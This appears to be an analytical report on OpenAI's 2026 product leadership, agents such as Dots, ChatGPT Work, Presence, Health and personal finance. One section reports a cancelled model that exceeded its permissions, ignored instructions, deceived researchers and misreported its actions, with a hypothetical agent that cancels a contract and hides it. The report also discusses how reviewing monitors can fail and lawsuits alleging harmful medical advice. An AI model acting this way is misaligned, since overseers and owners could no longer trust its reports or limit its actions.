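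With the merger, the combined product, rather than the user, has to decide whether a request needs an agent. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg wants an answer in seconds, while someone who asks for a week of menus within a budget may be happy to wait ten minutes. If the product starts an agent too often, ChatGPT becomes slower and uses more of OpenAI's scarce computing power. If it starts one too rarely, many people will never learn that the agent exists.

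nextbigwhat's *OpenAI's head of ChatGPT says most Internet actions will soon be taken* (2026), a 15 October summary of the interview, identifies Sottiaux as head of ChatGPT and also lists Codex and the new Dots agents among his responsibilities. ChatGPT is therefore very unlikely to have moved to Alexander's consumer group over the summer.

### Dots

OpenAI announced more than 20 products at the September conference, and Dots got the most attention. A dot is a personal agent that keeps working when its owner is not using it. Sottiaux had been describing such a product for almost a year. In late 2025 he expected Codex to start suggesting useful work on its own, and in May he imagined an agent that ran day and night and occasionally took instructions.

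Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the announcement. Its owner can reach it through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack, Microsoft Teams or a voice call. It learns the owner's preferences from feedback. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems among the advertised tasks.

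Unlike ChatGPT Work, which waits for an assignment, a dot may find its own. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, tried one in his business. It turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule and answered questions from his bookkeeper. To fill in part of an insurance form, it found his lease, looked at city websites and checked budget documents. Newton considered it highly capable and intuitive, though he had tested it only briefly, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

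Dots also let Sottiaux remove settings he disliked. ChatGPT asked people to choose a model and how hard it should think, and he joked that this practically required a doctorate in model selection. A dot's owner chooses only where to talk to it. At launch each person could have one dot. Sottiaux said that teams of dots would follow soon, and he already had a dot whose only job was to watch Twitter. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* also offered specialist dots to organizations.

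An agent with this much access can do a lot of damage, such as sending a confidential document to the wrong person or deleting the only copy of a file. In May Sottiaux had named trust, rather than ability, as the main obstacle to selling agents to companies. His team's remedies for Codex included limits on file and network access, and auto-review, in which another agent examines each action and stops the risky ones. Dots have their own permissions, action reviews and approvals.

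Sottiaux said on the podcast that OpenAI devotes some computing power to the agent's task and a large amount to watching the agent. An always-on product is already expensive because it works for many more hours than a chatbot, and this supervision adds to the cost. The checks can also fail, because a reviewing model may misunderstand a situation in the same way as the agent it reviews, particularly if the two learned from similar data.

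Cost may explain why OpenAI started with paying customers. Altman told reporters to expect a mass-market version "for billions of people someday", but gave no date. Meta, by contrast, had made its agent, Muse, free and intended to earn a share of the purchases it makes. Sottiaux planned to build all of Dots' abilities into ChatGPT, which by then had about 1.2 billion users. At launch, though, Dots was not available to the great majority of them, who use ChatGPT for free.

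### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day before it presented Dots, OpenAI said it had scrapped a nearly finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was due in October and was expected to be a large improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. In internal tests, it had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

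Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the new model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, according to Kanchwala in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. One measured whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately.

Both failings are especially serious in an agent like a dot. Suppose an owner asks one to find a cheaper phone contract. A dot that ignores the limits of the task might cancel the old contract before anyone has agreed to a new one. If it then reports that it only compared prices, the owner has no reason to check and may not notice until the phone stops working. People who use an ordinary chatbot can read everything it produces, but the owner of an always-on agent sees only a small part of its work and relies on its reports for the rest.

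Sottiaux raised the matter himself on the podcast. He said OpenAI had the model but had not released it, and that he was very proud of this because a company with more than a billion users could not gamble on safety. Dong's introduction calls the decision a delay and attributes it to strict standards for safety monitoring, but the quoted remarks support neither point. Sottiaux discussed monitoring as a use of computing power, and the other accounts describe a cancellation because of the model's own behavior.

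The decision set back his group, which had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and Codex the following month. The timing was convenient, however, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and OpenAI still had a new and capable model to offer. On the day of the Dots launch, its executives took care to assure customers that the agents ran on Astra. The episode is good evidence that poor safety results could stop a release at OpenAI in 2026, though the evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had held the model back while well behind its competitors.

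Sottiaux's personal role in the decision is unclear. He spoke of it as something "we" did, and Jain gave the technical reasons. Sottiaux must have had a say, as head of the products that would have used the model, but his pride in the outcome does not show that he argued for it.

### Doubts about the plan

Sottiaux is an unusual user of his own products. He gives Codex over 100 small tasks a day, mostly by voice, and writes down his thoughts and goals in files for the agent to read. Every morning it goes through his email, calendar and notes and lists what needs his attention. Most ChatGPT messages, however, are unrelated to work, and many of the people who send them have no projects to delegate, so the habits that made Codex successful inside OpenAI may be a poor guide to what these users would like.

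He seems aware of the difficulty. In late 2025 he said his team had not yet "cracked" how people should work with such a complicated system, and by autumn 2026 he still found the technology clumsy. He also warned that people who delegate everything may stop understanding their own work. Removing the model menu and merging Chat with Work are sensible changes for people who never wanted to learn the differences. He also has help from Tara Seshan, who, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *AI's third era*, leads product work on Codex and ChatGPT Work. She was one of the first five product managers at Stripe, Brockman's former company, and later led product at Watershed.

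Faults may also be harder to trace among ordinary users. When programmers complained in 2025 that Codex had become worse, the team investigated more than 30 possible causes, including differences in hardware and in how requests traveled through OpenAI's systems. The same request can produce different results each time, so it was hard even to confirm that there was a fault. Those programmers could often describe exactly what had gone wrong, whereas someone whose dot has chosen a slightly worse flight might never notice.

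A personal agent also depends on services that OpenAI does not own. Sottiaux's morning summary uses Gmail, which belongs to Google, the maker of Gemini. Dots answer messages in Microsoft's Teams and Salesforce's Slack, and both companies sell their own agents. Any of these three companies could restrict what an outside agent may read, charge for access or reserve the best features for its own product. Meta has an advantage because it owns WhatsApp and Instagram, where many people already talk to friends and businesses.

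Even a friendly company might have reasons to limit agents. Sottiaux predicted that agents would soon perform most actions on the internet, and gave the note-taking service Notion as an example of the consequences. Once Notion opens up to agents, they can produce heavy traffic, which strains its systems and its pricing. A service that charges per human user may earn nothing extra when a user's agent makes a thousand requests overnight.

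Sottiaux said that OpenAI would give makers of popular plugins a share of revenue and stop recommending plugins that people did not keep using. Sixteen partners had also agreed to let people sign in with their ChatGPT accounts. Access to 1.2 billion possible customers is attractive to a small company, but much less so to Google, which already has billions of users.

Microsoft's behavior suggests that rivals will sometimes cooperate. OpenAI is bringing its specialist dots to Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing a company's agents, so Microsoft has a part in the business even when the customer prefers OpenAI's agent. Without such an arrangement, an agent can still use computer control to click through a website as a person would, but this is usually slower than a direct connection, and the site's owner can try to block it.

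## Nick Turley and enterprise products

Nick Turley led ChatGPT from its start until May 2026, when Brockman gave the product to Sottiaux. Turley moved to enterprise products, where OpenAI's sales were growing every month but the company had trouble keeping the executives in charge.

### From philosophy to ChatGPT

Turley studied philosophy and computer science and wrote his senior thesis on whether rational people can disagree, according to Transcripts Wiki's *Nick Turley*, a profile based on his interviews. He was also a competitive jazz pianist and nearly went to music school. He worked on products at the file storage company Dropbox and then at Instacart, the grocery company that Simo ran before joining OpenAI. He says that working at Instacart during the pandemic taught him to work at the pace of a crisis.

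In 2022 Turley asked to skip the waiting list for DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, and got a job interview instead, according to Stellar Moments' podcast summary *ChatGPT's Next Act* (2026). OpenAI was still a research lab and had no particular role for him. Transcripts Wiki's *Nick Turley on ChatGPT* (2025) lists fixing the blinds and sending out nondisclosure agreements among his first tasks.

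Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI’s Nick Turley on transforming ChatGPT into an operating system*, writes that Turley joined OpenAI as head of ChatGPT, with the task of making money from the company's research. He must have received that title later, because ChatGPT did not exist when he joined. ChatGPT grew out of a hackathon, and OpenAI planned to run it as a demonstration for one month and then shut it down.

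ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by the end of March 2025. In early August, Turley announced that it was about to reach 700 million. It had 800 million in October and 900 million by March 2026.

### How he ran ChatGPT

The $20 subscription began as a way to limit demand. In ChatGPT's first months, so many people used it that OpenAI's systems kept failing, and Turley recalled having "this kind of panic attack" because the company urgently needed a paid plan. To find a price, he posted a Google form in a Discord chat group with "the four questions you're supposed to ask". Willison (2025), a programmer, reproduced the account on his blog from a podcast interview.

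The four questions probably came from a standard pricing survey, in which people say at what price a product would seem suspiciously cheap, a bargain, expensive but acceptable, and too expensive. The method is quick, but people in a Discord group about AI were probably more enthusiastic than the average customer, and nobody had to pay what they said they would.

Turley chose the $20 price in days, for a product he had recently expected to shut down. OpenAI had considered charging slightly more. Other companies copied the price, and Turley later wondered whether he had wiped out some of the industry's market value by setting it too low. OpenAI reported 50 million subscribers in March 2026. At that number, each extra dollar a month would bring in $600 million a year if nobody canceled.

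In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which many people had been talking to for over a year. Some had become attached to its manner and objected strongly. OpenAI quickly brought it back, as Heath recounts in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*. According to NE Herald, the demand surprised Turley, and he said it would change how OpenAI retired models.

When a better model replaces an old one, someone who talked to the old one every evening may feel they are talking to a different person. The same change looks like an ordinary software update if the model's purpose is to answer questions. Turley had usage figures for hundreds of millions of people but still missed how such users might react, perhaps because a lonely user and a busy programmer can send the same number of messages.

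The attachment also made safety harder. In late September Turley announced that OpenAI was testing a system that sends sensitive or emotional messages to a different model. If someone chatting with GPT-4o about dinner writes that life is not worth living, the system may send that message to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. Each message is routed separately, so GPT-4o may answer again when the conversation returns to dinner.

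ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Users who did not ask might notice only that the tone had changed, when a familiar tone mattered most to them. Turley acknowledged users' strong reactions when he explained the system. The system could also mistake a line from a sad novel for a cry for help, or miss a real one.

Commercial pressure was growing at the same time. In October 2025 OpenAI executives declared a "code orange", according to a New York Times report cited by Gizmodo. They said ChatGPT faced intense competition and the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and they wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Altman raised this to "code red" on 1 December. In a memo, he called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move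 In* (2025).

The list of improvements was fairly ordinary: more speed, reliability and personalization, and answers to a wider range of questions. Turley said publicly that the focus was "to keep making ChatGPT more capable" and to expand access around the world, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman declares a ‘code red’ for ChatGPT as Gemini usage surges*. He also named online search as one of ChatGPT's biggest opportunities, Newsday reported. Search was the main business of Google, whose Gemini was the rival that worried Altman.

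The Information wrote that the success of the push could depend on Turley, who was then 30 and little known outside OpenAI. Admirers told its reporters that he was good at starting products quickly and at getting OpenAI's factions of researchers and engineers to agree. Five months later, OpenAI reorganized its products around agents, which it had put on hold for the code red, and put the head of Codex in charge of ChatGPT.

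### Who had run the enterprise business

Dataconomy reports that OpenAI started selling ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for large organizations, in 2023, before Anthropic or Google had a comparable product. By early 2026, OpenAI claimed more than five million business users. NE Herald called a similar number from 2025 "paying business customers", but these were almost certainly individual accounts, because OpenAI counted just over two million businesses in August 2026, twice as many as a year earlier.

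Several people shared responsibility for this market, partly because building a product and selling it are different jobs. One team might design and build a tool that lets a bank stop ChatGPT from opening certain files, for example, while sales staff win the bank's business and persuade it to renew. Narayanan led the engineering of business applications until he resigned in April 2026. The revenue chief, first Denise Dresser and from August Dali Rajic, led sales.

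Barret Zoph was a vice president at OpenAI working on post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. He left in 2024 to co-found Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. He returned in mid-January 2026 and reported directly to Simo, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). About a week later, Simo put him in charge of selling AI to businesses, in a memo that Fortune (2026) described.

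Dresser had started as revenue chief only weeks earlier, so OpenAI now had two new leaders for business sales. It is unclear how they divided the work. Zoph's research background may have helped him explain to customers what the models could do, but he had no obvious experience running a sales force. Dresser had spent her whole career in enterprise technology, as she wrote in *The next phase of enterprise AI* (2026).

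Zoph left in June, five months after his return. Field (2026), in *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*, reported that OpenAI confirmed the departure and that Zoph said goodbye to colleagues on Slack. Neither OpenAI nor Zoph gave a reason. Turley had taken over enterprise products about a month earlier, and Simo, who had hired Zoph, had been on leave since April. Either change could have made the job less attractive, but there is no direct evidence that either did.

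Turley did not formally take over Zoph's job. Field called Zoph the head of enterprise AI sales, while Turley's group was one of Brockman's four product groups. In practice, selling enterprise AI and developing it are hard to separate. A hospital may refuse to sign a contract until OpenAI promises a missing feature, which engineers then have to schedule.

### What companies need

OpenAI said that Turley would no longer work on consumer products. This was a sharp limit, since he had spent three and a half years on ChatGPT, which people use mostly for private purposes. It was also somewhat artificial, because employees see much the same application at work as at home, and the work version differs mainly in what the employer can control.

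A company with 20,000 employees needs rules that apply to all of them and someone who can enforce those rules, whereas a person with a private account decides alone which files to share. In ChatGPT's versions for large organizations and universities, administrators decide who may use the agent, which company information it can see, which tools it can connect to and what it may do with them. They can also inspect records of conversations and actions. According to SiliconANGLE's report on ChatGPT Work, an organization nervous about agents can specify in advance which sensitive actions are allowed.

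Spending needs similar rules, because an employee who schedules an elaborate report every hour can cost far more than a colleague who asks a few questions a day. Administrators can set a standard limit, raise it for some groups or people, and review requests for increases. Each request includes the employee's reasons and details of the project.

Data protection is harder because a useful agent has to read confidential material. The customer and OpenAI need to agree on what the agent may read, what the system records, how long it keeps the records, where it stores them and who can open them. OpenAI also applies the auto-review it uses in Codex, which should stop an agent preparing a sales presentation from sending a client's price list outside the company. Limiting the agent's access to the price list would be safer because it does not depend on a model's judgment.

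The agent must also work with the company's existing systems, such as its customer database, document store and calendar. Each may have its own permissions, and some may be decades old. Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to deal with this, the Frontier platform, which OpenAI released in February. Large companies can use it to build agents, connect them to existing systems and manage them together.

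Many companies also need people to help them. Ashley Kramer, whom TechRadar called OpenAI's "enterprise boss", said she judged success by whether customers moved from pilot projects to real use. A pilot may involve 20 volunteers and a few well-organized documents, while real use involves outdated files, employees who never asked for the tool, and a legal department that wants to know who is responsible for the agent's mistakes.

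### ChatGPT Work

OpenAI launched two large products for this market in July, within two weeks of each other. The first, ChatGPT Work, was the workplace agent built on Codex. OpenAI had noticed that more than a million of Codex's five million weekly users were using it for something other than software development. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) advertises the agent for jobs such as explaining why a month's spending missed the budget or turning customer research into a marketing campaign.

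The user describes a goal and can connect services such as Slack, Google Drive or Salesforce. The agent gathers what it needs and produces a spreadsheet, document, set of slides or small website. The user can watch it work, change the instructions and approve important actions. The agent can also repeat a job on a schedule or start one in response to an event, for example updating a presentation whenever a customer emails new comments.

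Nvidia, Virgin Atlantic and the software companies Zapier and RingCentral tested it before the launch. Zapier had it review thousands of sales leads a month. It tracked potential customers through the company's records and emails, identified where staff had failed to follow up, and found possible sales worth at least a million dollars. At OpenAI, the finance team said closing the books and preparing forecasts now took hours instead of days. A salesperson used it to prepare a tailored demonstration for a customer within 24 hours, a job that usually took weeks.

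These are plausible examples of time saved, but OpenAI chose them, and they leave out much of what a buyer would need to know. The Zapier figure is for potential sales, so it depends on how many of the neglected customers would have bought something. The finance example leaves out the cost of running the agent and the time people spent checking its work. A controlled test, of the kind Raji's former company specialized in, could compare the costs, errors and output of teams with and without the agent.

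Reuters (2026) presented the launch of ChatGPT Work as part of a growing competition to sell AI for professional work. But OpenAI offered the product to individuals as well as organizations. On the web and on phones, it released ChatGPT Work first to large organizations, universities and subscribers to its expensive Pro plan, and a few days later to smaller businesses and Plus subscribers.

The announcement does not mention Turley. The agent runs on Codex technology inside ChatGPT and serves both private and business users, so it fits Sottiaux's group much better than Turley's. Turley's staff may have worked on the administrators' controls or advised on what companies wanted, but no available account confirms either. OpenAI's most important launch for office workers after the reorganization is therefore little evidence of how well he was doing in the new job.

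### OpenAI Presence

OpenAI Presence, announced on 22 July, is a better fit for an enterprise group. It provides agents that talk to a company's customers or employees by voice or chat and handle matters such as billing errors, insurance claims and broken laptops. Each agent gets only the information and system access its job requires (OpenAI, 2026). The company decides what the agent may do alone, when it needs approval and when it must pass the conversation to a person.

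If a customer calls about being charged twice for a phone contract, the agent checks the caller's identity, looks up the account, finds the second charge and applies the company's refund policy. It might refund $30 immediately but ask an employee before refunding $3,000. If the caller threatens to sue, it might immediately transfer the call to an employee, with a summary so the caller does not have to explain the problem again.

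OpenAI's engineers or selected partners set up each agent with the customer. They first agree on what the agent should achieve, then connect it to the company's systems and write down the policies it must follow. After security, privacy and legal reviews, they test it on simulated conversations, including difficult ones, and roll it out gradually. Once the agent is running, Codex analyzes conversations that went badly and suggests changes, which people test and approve. OpenAI warns on its help page that uploading the company's documents is not enough to make an agent ready.

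OpenAI uses Presence for its own English-language telephone support. It said that the agent resolved 75% of incoming issues without human help and that one round of improvements had cut the share of calls passed to people by 15 percentage points in ten days. This is a strong result for open-ended phone calls, but OpenAI did not explain how it counted an issue as resolved, and the figure may include callers who gave up. People who phone an AI company may also be more patient with an AI agent than customers of a bank or an airline would be.

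There was less evidence from other companies. The bank BBVA was "exploring" voice support in Mexico, SoftBank was testing conversations in Japanese, and the insurer IAG was considering the agent for busy periods such as severe storms. None reported savings or customer satisfaction at the launch. All three had good reasons to be careful, since a wrong answer could embarrass the company or, if it concerned insurance after a flood, leave a family without money for repairs.

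The need for engineers also limits growth. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Presence was open only to a small number of companies at first, and that admission depended partly on whether OpenAI had enough people to do the work. ChatGPT can add a million users without meeting with each one, but if every Presence customer needs weeks of attention from skilled engineers, the business will look more like consulting, with higher costs for each new sale. Partners can take on some of the work, and the engineers may learn to reuse what they built for earlier customers.

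The basic design of Presence probably predates Turley's time in charge. The product appeared less than ten weeks after he took over, and OpenAI said it had developed it through years of work with customers. OpenAI did not name him in this announcement either. His group may have prepared the product for release and would be a logical group to run it, but OpenAI has not said who does.

By then OpenAI offered companies several overlapping ways to get agents. Employees could make their own "workspace agents" in ChatGPT or Slack, a technical department could use Frontier, and OpenAI's engineers could set up Presence. OpenAI also offered ChatGPT Work, and it added Dots in September. Each product suits a somewhat different job, but a customer could wonder which to buy. Simo had complained in March that OpenAI had too many apps, and the same problem was returning in its business products.

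In October, OpenAI simplified part of its enterprise offering by beginning to stop large organizations from creating new custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up with users' own instructions and files. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), customers should make plugins instead, though accounts that meet the US government's FedRAMP security standard are exempt. Existing custom GPTs continue to work until their retirement dates. Turley had learned from GPT-4o how much users can dislike losing something familiar. Retiring custom GPTs gradually was a more careful approach, but it is unknown whether he had any part in the decision.

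OpenAI addressed small companies separately in *Introducing the ChatGPT for small business program* (2026), which came out the day before Presence and was aimed at owners who have to do their own marketing, accounting and sales. These owners have little use for a team of visiting engineers. They would also fall outside Turley's job if it covered only critical industries, as the narrower descriptions of it suggest.

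### Why OpenAI moved him

It is unclear whether Turley still held the job in early December 2026. There seems to have been no announcement that he had left or recent confirmation that he remained. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the move. The last clear description of his role dates from June.

AI Engineer's *Alexander Embiricos*, a later conference speaker profile from 2026, lists Embiricos as OpenAI's head of enterprise product. He had been the lead product manager for Codex under Sottiaux. The job title alone is not good evidence that he replaced Turley, because he might work for Turley, or he might handle the general business version of ChatGPT within the core group while Turley handles particular industries.

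The favorable explanation for Turley's move in May is that OpenAI sent a proven product manager where it most needed one. OpenAI had declared the business market a priority, and Narayanan had just resigned. Turley had built a product that people often started using at home and then took to work. His reputation for settling disagreements would also help in a group that had to negotiate with Sottiaux over features, with the sales staff over promises to customers, and with researchers over what the models could safely do.

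The less favorable explanation is that OpenAI wanted someone else to run its main product. ChatGPT gained about 50 million weekly users a month between March and August 2025, but only about 20 million a month between October and the following March. Growth then returned to roughly 50 million a month, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave a total of 1.2 billion at the end of September. Turley was in charge during the slowdown and had left before most of the recovery. These round figures are weak evidence about any one manager, because new models, changes in competition and expansion into new countries could all have affected growth.

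A disagreement over strategy seems unlikely, because Sottiaux pursued much the same plan as Turley. In October 2025 Turley wanted to make ChatGPT into a kind of operating system, with other companies' apps inside it, and in March 2026 he described an assistant that would act for people without waiting for questions. Sottiaux had already built the agent that this plan required, and a merged product needed one head. Choosing him meant finding Turley another job, even if everyone was satisfied with Turley's work.

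Both explanations may be partly true. Turley moved to an important area, but he lost direct control of the application that most business customers use, and his new group reportedly had a narrower scope than his old job. The move would look more like a promotion if OpenAI had also given him the general business version of ChatGPT and a large engineering staff.

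## Ashley Alexander and consumer products

Ashley Alexander had been at OpenAI for nine months, working only on health, when Brockman put her in charge of consumer products. The new role added shopping and personal finance to her job. It also brought a new difficulty, because she had to build features in all three areas for an application that Sottiaux ran.

### From Instagram to health

Alexander worked at Facebook and Instagram for 12 years, according to Efrati, who writes an AI newsletter for The Information. Her last position there was co-head of product at Instagram, according to AINews. She became OpenAI's vice president of health products in August 2025. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI expands healthcare team*, she wrote that technology was advancing so fast that, for the first time, she felt her skills could "really bend the curve on healthcare quality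 and access".

Alexander had learned those skills working on consumer apps, not in medicine. Two months earlier, OpenAI had hired Nate Gross, a physician and co-founder of Doximity, a professional network for doctors, to lead its healthcare strategy. He was to work with clinicians and researchers and bring the products to market, while Alexander built them. At that point her job covered products for patients, doctors and hospitals.

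OpenAI had already shown interest in health. In May 2025 it released HealthBench, a test of how well AI models handle medical conversations, and Altman emphasized GPT-5's medical knowledge when he presented the model in August. But until then, other companies had built most of the health products that used OpenAI's models.

### ChatGPT Health

The first large product of Alexander's time there was ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI opened to a small group from a waiting list on 7 January 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. Most of them had to describe their situation from memory or upload documents one at a time.

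ChatGPT Health let users connect sources of health data to ChatGPT. The company b.well supplied medical records from American hospitals and clinics, including test results and visit summaries. Apple Health supplied data on sleep and exercise. Users could also connect Function, which sells laboratory tests, and apps such as MyFitnessPal, Weight Watchers and Peloton. A user could then ask how her cholesterol was changing, and ChatGPT would look up the earlier results itself.

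OpenAI kept all this in a separate part of ChatGPT, with its own files and memories. Information could flow in from ordinary chats but not back out to them. If a user had mentioned in an ordinary chat that he had just moved to another city, ChatGPT could take that into account when he asked about his sleep in Health. But if he discussed a diagnosis in Health, ChatGPT could not bring it up later while helping him write a job application. OpenAI also promised not to train its main models on Health conversations.

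OpenAI said the product was meant to explain test results, prepare people for appointments and help them compare insurance plans, not to diagnose or treat. In practice, it is hard to explain results without moving into diagnosis. A patient who asks what a low iron level means usually wants to know what is wrong with her, and a good explanation has to mention the likely causes.

More than 260 physicians had helped OpenAI decide what makes a good answer, commenting on the models' output over 600,000 times in two years. HealthBench also uses their judgments. For each conversation, physicians list what a response should contain or avoid, and the model's score depends on how many of these criteria it meets. For a question about chest pain, the list might reward advice to call an ambulance and penalize a long explanation that leaves this advice until the end. The test is closer to real use than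 a multiple-choice medical exam, though OpenAI both designs it and reports the scores.

Later in January OpenAI bought Torch, a startup that combined laboratory results, lists of medicines and recordings of doctors' visits. OpenAI had expected to open ChatGPT Health to everyone within weeks, but doing so took more than six months.

### The end of the separate space

By the general release on 23 July, OpenAI had changed the design and reversed the name to Health in ChatGPT. It had found that people with access held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the special section. A member of the health team told reporters that people find it hard to separate their health from the rest of their lives, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. For example, someone looking for a recipe wants ChatGPT to remember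 a nut allergy without first opening another part of the app.

ChatGPT can now use connected health information in any conversation if the user allows it. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the release is open to American adults on free and paid plans, on the web and on iPhones. By then, more than 300 million people were asking ChatGPT health questions each week.

The new design is more convenient, but it removes the protection that OpenAI emphasized in January. For example, ChatGPT might recommend a restaurant that suits a user's medication while her colleagues are looking at the screen. Her health information would then appear where she did not expect it, even though nobody had stolen any data and the answer may be correct.

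In July, ChatGPT by default asked users to approve each use of their connected medical records, though they could turn these requests off. OpenAI changed this in September, according to its help page *Health in ChatGPT*. New Health connections now follow the user's general plugin setting, which defaults to "Allow low-risk actions". This setting is one step more permissive than one that allows reading, so it presumably lets ChatGPT read medical records without asking each time.

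By November ChatGPT could also send updates unprompted, such as when a new test result arrived or Apple Health data showed a new trend. The help page has instructions for parents to turn Health off on a teenager's linked account, which suggests that OpenAI had extended the product to teenagers after limiting the July release to adults. ChatGPT still could not change hospital records or write to Apple Health.

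### Privacy

The main legal objection to ChatGPT Health dates from its January launch. Goldman (2026) noted in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* that OpenAI did not describe the product as compliant with HIPAA, which generally does not cover such apps. Patients who connect their records therefore depend mainly on OpenAI's promises, other consumer laws and their settings.

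OpenAI promises to encrypt connected health information more heavily than ordinary chats. It also promises not to use connected records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its main models or target advertising, regardless of the user's settings for other chats. Before ChatGPT sends health information to another service, for example to share a training plan with a running partner, OpenAI says additional checks compare the message with what the user asked for.

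Users could easily miss two gaps. If someone types in symptoms without using any connected data, only the ordinary rules on training apply, even if the symptoms are more revealing than anything in the records. Deletion also takes several steps. When a user disconnects a hospital, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but information that ChatGPT has already repeated in a conversation stays until the user deletes that conversation. ChatGPT can also form memories from health conversations, though not directly from the records, and these memories have separate controls.

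In a January survey reported in EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*, 84% of American consumers who used AI for health information used ChatGPT, compared with 49% for Google's Gemini. The survey is weak evidence of how many will connect their data, because giving a chatbot ten years of medical records requires much more trust than asking it about a headache.

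### Accuracy and the lawsuits

The July release came one day after a Florida man sued to block it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026). He claimed that dangerous advice from ChatGPT in 2025 had delayed his treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill within hours. With the nonprofit Tech Justice Law, he asked for damages and a court order to stop the health product until independent evaluators found it safe.

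At the briefing, a reporter asked Alexander about the case. She said that hundreds of millions of people already look for health information online, that many lack timely care, and that "treating chatbots as the whole story" behind medical decisions oversimplifies them. She had said earlier that the average American appointment lasts less than 15 minutes.

This is a reasonable argument for offering some health information, since the alternative for many people is a search engine or nothing. But it leaves open whether ChatGPT's advice to this man was wrong. Poor access to doctors also makes mistakes more dangerous, because people are less able to check an answer with a professional.

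Alexander also said that in OpenAI's tests, its latest GPT-5 models sent people to emergency care more than 99% of the time when they needed it, and avoided sending them unnecessarily 99% of the time. These are excellent results, but at ChatGPT's size even a small error rate affects many people. If one in every 1,000 of the 300 million weekly users described a real emergency, and ChatGPT were right exactly 99% of the time, it would miss 3,000 emergencies a week. It would also send about three million people to an emergency room unnecessarily, around ten for every correct referral. The real number of false alarms is probably much lower, because test cases tend to be harder than everyday questions about diets or sore knees.

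OpenAI has also said that every version of GPT-5.6 beat GPT-5.5 on a harder test, HealthBench Professional. Its strongest health model in July, GPT-5.6 Sol, was available only to paying users. Fierce Healthcare cites outside research in *Nature Medicine* and the *BMJ* that found chatbots can give inaccurate, inconsistent or dangerous medical advice.

Connected records should prevent some mistakes, such as recommending a painkiller that interacts with a prescription, but they can also introduce new ones. OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay on a patient's list after she has stopped taking it. Rebecca Soskin Hicks, a pediatrician who helps lead OpenAI's network of physicians, said the company was now testing its models with connected data as well as with questions alone. It is unclear whether the 99% figures include such tests.

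Cara (2026), in *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice*, reports on a second lawsuit, filed against OpenAI in late October by the parents of a 31-year-old software engineer who died in February, probably from severe seizures. They allege that ChatGPT coached her to come off her seizure medication quickly and encouraged her not to tell her doctor. If that is true, ChatGPT gave terrible advice even though it had information about her medication, so more data might not have solved the problem. No court has tested the claim yet. Neither lawsuit is good evidence about the July product, since both concern earlier conversations, but both describe the kind of harm that a disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment does little to prevent.

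### Personal finance

OpenAI released its personal finance tools on 15 May, the day Brockman announced the reorganization, so Alexander took over a finished first version. iAfrica reports that OpenAI had acquired the team behind Hiro, a personal finance startup, a month earlier. The tools were first offered as a preview to American subscribers to the expensive Pro plan, according to Mehta's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for personal finance, will let you connect bank accounts* (2026).

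Users connect their accounts through Plaid, which links more than 12,000 financial institutions to other companies' apps. ChatGPT then shows their spending, subscriptions, upcoming bills and investments, and can answer questions about them. It can read balances and transactions but cannot move money (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI also planned a connection to Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software.

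The connection lets ChatGPT give much more specific advice. BenefitsPRO (2026) gives the example of ChatGPT telling a user which credit card to pay off first, and how much to pay. Suppose she has $500 to spare and owes money on two cards, at 28% and 18% interest. Putting the money toward the first card saves about $140 over a year, compared with about $90 for the second. Without account access, she would have to know that the interest rates matter and look them up. ChatGPT can also see from her accounts that her rent is due on Friday and that she cannot really spare $500.

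OpenAI said that more than 200 million users had asked ChatGPT for help with budgeting, investments and similar topics, and that ChatGPT was no replacement for professional financial advice. As in health, the product is most useful when its help is closest to a professional's.

Alexander's group presumably oversaw the expansion that followed. OpenAI opened the tools to American Plus subscribers on 30 June, according to Hall's *OpenAI's personal finance features for ChatGPT expands to more customers* (2026). On 12 November it added them to the Mac desktop app, where users can connect bank, credit card and investment accounts from the sidebar, according to IT之家's *Mac版ChatGPT新增“财务”入口* (2026). OpenAI's help page on the product also describes a separate connection for Experian credit reports, and "financial memories" that users can view or delete.

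### Shopping and payments

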